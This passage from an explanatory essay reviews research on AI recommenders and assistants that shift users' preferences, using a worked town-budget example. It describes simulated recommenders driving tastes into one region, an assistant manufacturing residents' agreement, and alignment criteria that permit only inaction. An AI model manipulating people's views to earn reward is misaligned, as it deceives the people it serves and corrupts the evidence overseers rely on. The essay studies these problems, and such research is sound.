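where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. All three terms judge the items that the user actually picks. Her tastes can therefore change at little cost if she would also have liked those items without the recommender's influence.

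In a simulation, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences into one small region, a clear case of induced convergence. Users in that region chose less randomly, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. The recommender scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their random-item preferences. Adding the two extra terms changed these scores to 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, respectively. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% in this comparison.

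No real people took part, and the experimenters designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by manipulating them. The method also assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. When the researchers used their learned model of users to judge the recommender without the penalty terms, it scored 8.91 in total instead of 6.33. The model still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, which is encouraging for a designer who only has to choose between the two.

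Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will also penalise harmless changes, because nobody can list every safe one in advance. Random advice would be a poor baseline for the town, since residents without an assistant wouldn't get random answers about the landfill. The holdout group would be a better one, but the method could still penalise the assistant for telling Vera about the landfill.

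### Dividing the work between systems

The council could have one system advise residents and another learn what they value. The council would score the adviser on the accuracy of its answers and never on how satisfied residents were with the budget. The learner would run the surveys and give no advice. Neither system would then gain by making residents agree.

Using a separate learner removes an incentive but doesn't remove the advisers' influence from the evidence. If system B's users average 61 with a standard deviation of 10, a separate learner will find the same distribution. It needs records of who talked to which adviser, and data from some people who talked to none.

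Researchers have proposed partial versions of this separation. Farquhar and colleagues discuss "decoupled approval", in which a system takes one action and gets a rating for another. A resident might receive one reply about buses and rate a different one, so flattery in the reply she received couldn't improve that reply's rating. But an assistant that gradually changed her outlook could still affect all her later ratings.

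Another proposal, from Krueger's group, is to regularly move recommenders between groups of users, so that each recommender benefits less from tastes it has shaped. When Farquhar and colleagues simulated this, it slowed learning at first, which kept the drift in tastes small. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift grew. Swapping would also do little in a town where every system pushed residents towards 70, because each replacement would push them the same way.

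Keeping several independent advisers helps most with questions of fact. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the diversity prediction theorem, which in terms of squared errors says

error of the average = average error − diversity of the estimates.

Suppose the landfill's seepage will reach the wells in 80 years, and three advisers estimate 60, 90 and 105. Their squared errors average 375, and the variance of their estimates is 350. The squared error of their average is the difference, 25, because the average is 85, which is 5 years too high. If all three had said 105, the variance would have been zero, and the town would have been wrong by 25 years.

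Consulting several advisers about how much weight future generations deserve mainly helps the council interpret agreement, and only if the advisers don't share a bias. In one extension of the model, all the assistants have the same values, written by a developer. These values draw people towards one centre even when the people have little influence on one another.

Residents' views can also converge when they talk to each other. Suppose the valley's circumstances favour 30 and the hill's favour 70. If a valley resident and a hill resident learn as strongly from each other as from their own circumstances, their views settle at about 43 and 57 in the model. Personal assistants neither cause nor prevent this in the model, because each assistant has come to match its user's views by then. So the council can't assume that giving residents separate assistants will keep their views independent.

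### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

These designs differ on which version of a person should judge what the system does. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers in 2024, and all of them are either too permissive or too cautious.

| Notion of alignment | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
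| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock her in, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been by then without the system | Gives up improvements only the system could bring, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often permits little except inaction |
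| Myopic reward | The person now, with no later steps counted | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version, such as her idealised self | Somebody must choose the version, and the system can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

The natural shifts reward looks attractive for the town because the town can estimate it from a holdout group. The assistant would judge December's budget by what residents would have thought in December without the assistant, so it could follow changes in their views that would have happened anyway. But this reward doesn't protect Derek. Without the system, he would go on wanting to be a poet and never become one. The reward would use those preferences to judge every step, so the system would still earn the most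 reward by making him a poet.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, starts from a stricter test called unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person that the system could bring about must expect to do at least as well as if the system did nothing:

expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ, for every reachable θ.

The system then chooses a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that any change that made the policy better for one version of the person would make it worse for another.

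By Bob's original standards, leaving him alone for three steps is worth 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories in one step and leaving him alone in the other two is worth 10 + 10 − 100 = −80. Any policy that shows him conspiracy theories therefore fails, however much the converted Bob would like it, and the only policy left is to leave him alone.

In the town, the assistant could tell Vera about the landfill if Vera at 30 and Vera at 50 would both rather know. But the test also requires the agreement of every other version of Vera that the assistant could produce. If it could convince her that the county survey was a plot to raise taxes, that version of her might prefer that nobody had mentioned the landfill. The assistant would then have to keep quiet, even if it never intended to mislead her. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of a person, so this test may allow it to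 do less.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. They expect designers to face a trade-off between staying cautious and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their deliberately simple examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change.

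### Keeping up with values that change

A system could try to hold people to their recorded values only until they have good reason to change them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* calls this adaptive alignment. The assistant's pull towards a person's past values, α, weakens when her current values are far from what suits her circumstances, and recovers once she has adapted. In a simulation, this let people adapt after a sudden change when a constant pull had kept them stuck in their old values. It worked better when the assistant also updated its record of their values faster.

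The formula is difficult to apply because it uses the distance between V and E, so the assistant has to know E, the values that suit a person's circumstances. It might estimate E from a county survey when the question is how to protect the wells. But if the council asks how much the future should count, a system that already knew E would hardly need to learn the answer from residents. The paper also warns that rapid adjustments could make the system swing back and forth.

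*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how to train systems on moral judgements that vary over time. If people have legitimately changed their minds, the builders can weight earlier and later answers differently. If the changes are random, the builders should use training methods that tolerate noise. To choose between these methods, they need to know why the answers changed, which the assistant's records of Vera and Colin don't show.

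### Acting on agreement that may be manufactured

The council may have to decide before anyone has found a good design. It can start by discounting the estimated share of the agreement that the system caused. In the worked trial, the assistants caused between 60% and 90% of a 300-point fall in variance. If the council counts only the rest of that fall, the standard deviation is between about 17 and 19 instead of 10.

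The mean needs discounting too. If answers follow a bell curve, about 86% of system B's users want future generations to get more than half the weight, compared with about 54% of the holdout group. The council should plan for a nearly even split. If it wants its estimate to include what residents would learn from balanced information, it can add 1 point to the holdout group's mean, since the two-sided leaflet raised answers by that much. The majority would then be about 57%.

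It can also keep its options open. Yudkowsky wanted his system to do this wherever humanity's future choices were unpredictable. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the system was to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely. The council could pay for a year of monitoring at the wells and postpone closing the clinic, then survey residents again after a period without the assistant. But waiting is also a choice, and if the leak gets harder to stop each year, it favours the present whatever residents want.

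Yudkowsky's other safeguard was to require more agreement for steering than for forbidding. He wanted the system to be "conservative about saying 'yes,'" and to listen carefully for "no". For example, an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy all the cheesecakes.

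In the town, the council might require 90% support to write a particular weight into the budget but only 60% to rule out giving the future no weight at all. An assistant would then have to influence many more people to get a weight of 60 adopted. The council would have to frame proposals carefully, since forbidding every weight except 60 is the same as choosing 60. Yudkowsky's rule allows for this, because it requires less agreement only when the set of futures to avoid is narrow. An easy veto creates another risk, because if 10% of residents can block a proposal, the assistant needs to win over only 100 of them to stop something that the other 900 want.

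Yudkowsky withdrew the rule requiring broad agreement from the core of his design in the same paper. He realised that he had confused describing a good world to live in with describing a starting procedure that people could use to choose something better. The rule might suit a good world, but in a starting procedure it would also protect the programmers' original choices, because people would need the same broad agreement to replace them. He saw a similar trap in compromise, which is almost impossible to get rid of "if you have to compromise on how to get rid of it". He would therefore allow the rule in the starting procedure only if it didn't make large improvements too difficult.

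The same thing could happen in the town. Suppose officials set the first budget's weight at 50 and require 90% support to change it. If 85% of residents came to favour 60 after careful reflection, the weight would still stay at the officials' guess of 50. The problem would be worse if changing the 90% rule also took 90% support. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong enough win might need to carry the power to rewrite the whole procedure, but this correction has its own risk, because an assistant that could manufacture such a win would gain far more than a favourable budget.

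The council can reduce both risks by keeping the high threshold for budget decisions that are hard to undo and letting an ordinary majority change the threshold itself. It should hold that vote only after residents have spent several months without the assistant and have read both sides of the case. Some of the assistant's influence may outlast those months, so the council should also check whether the holdout group votes the same way.
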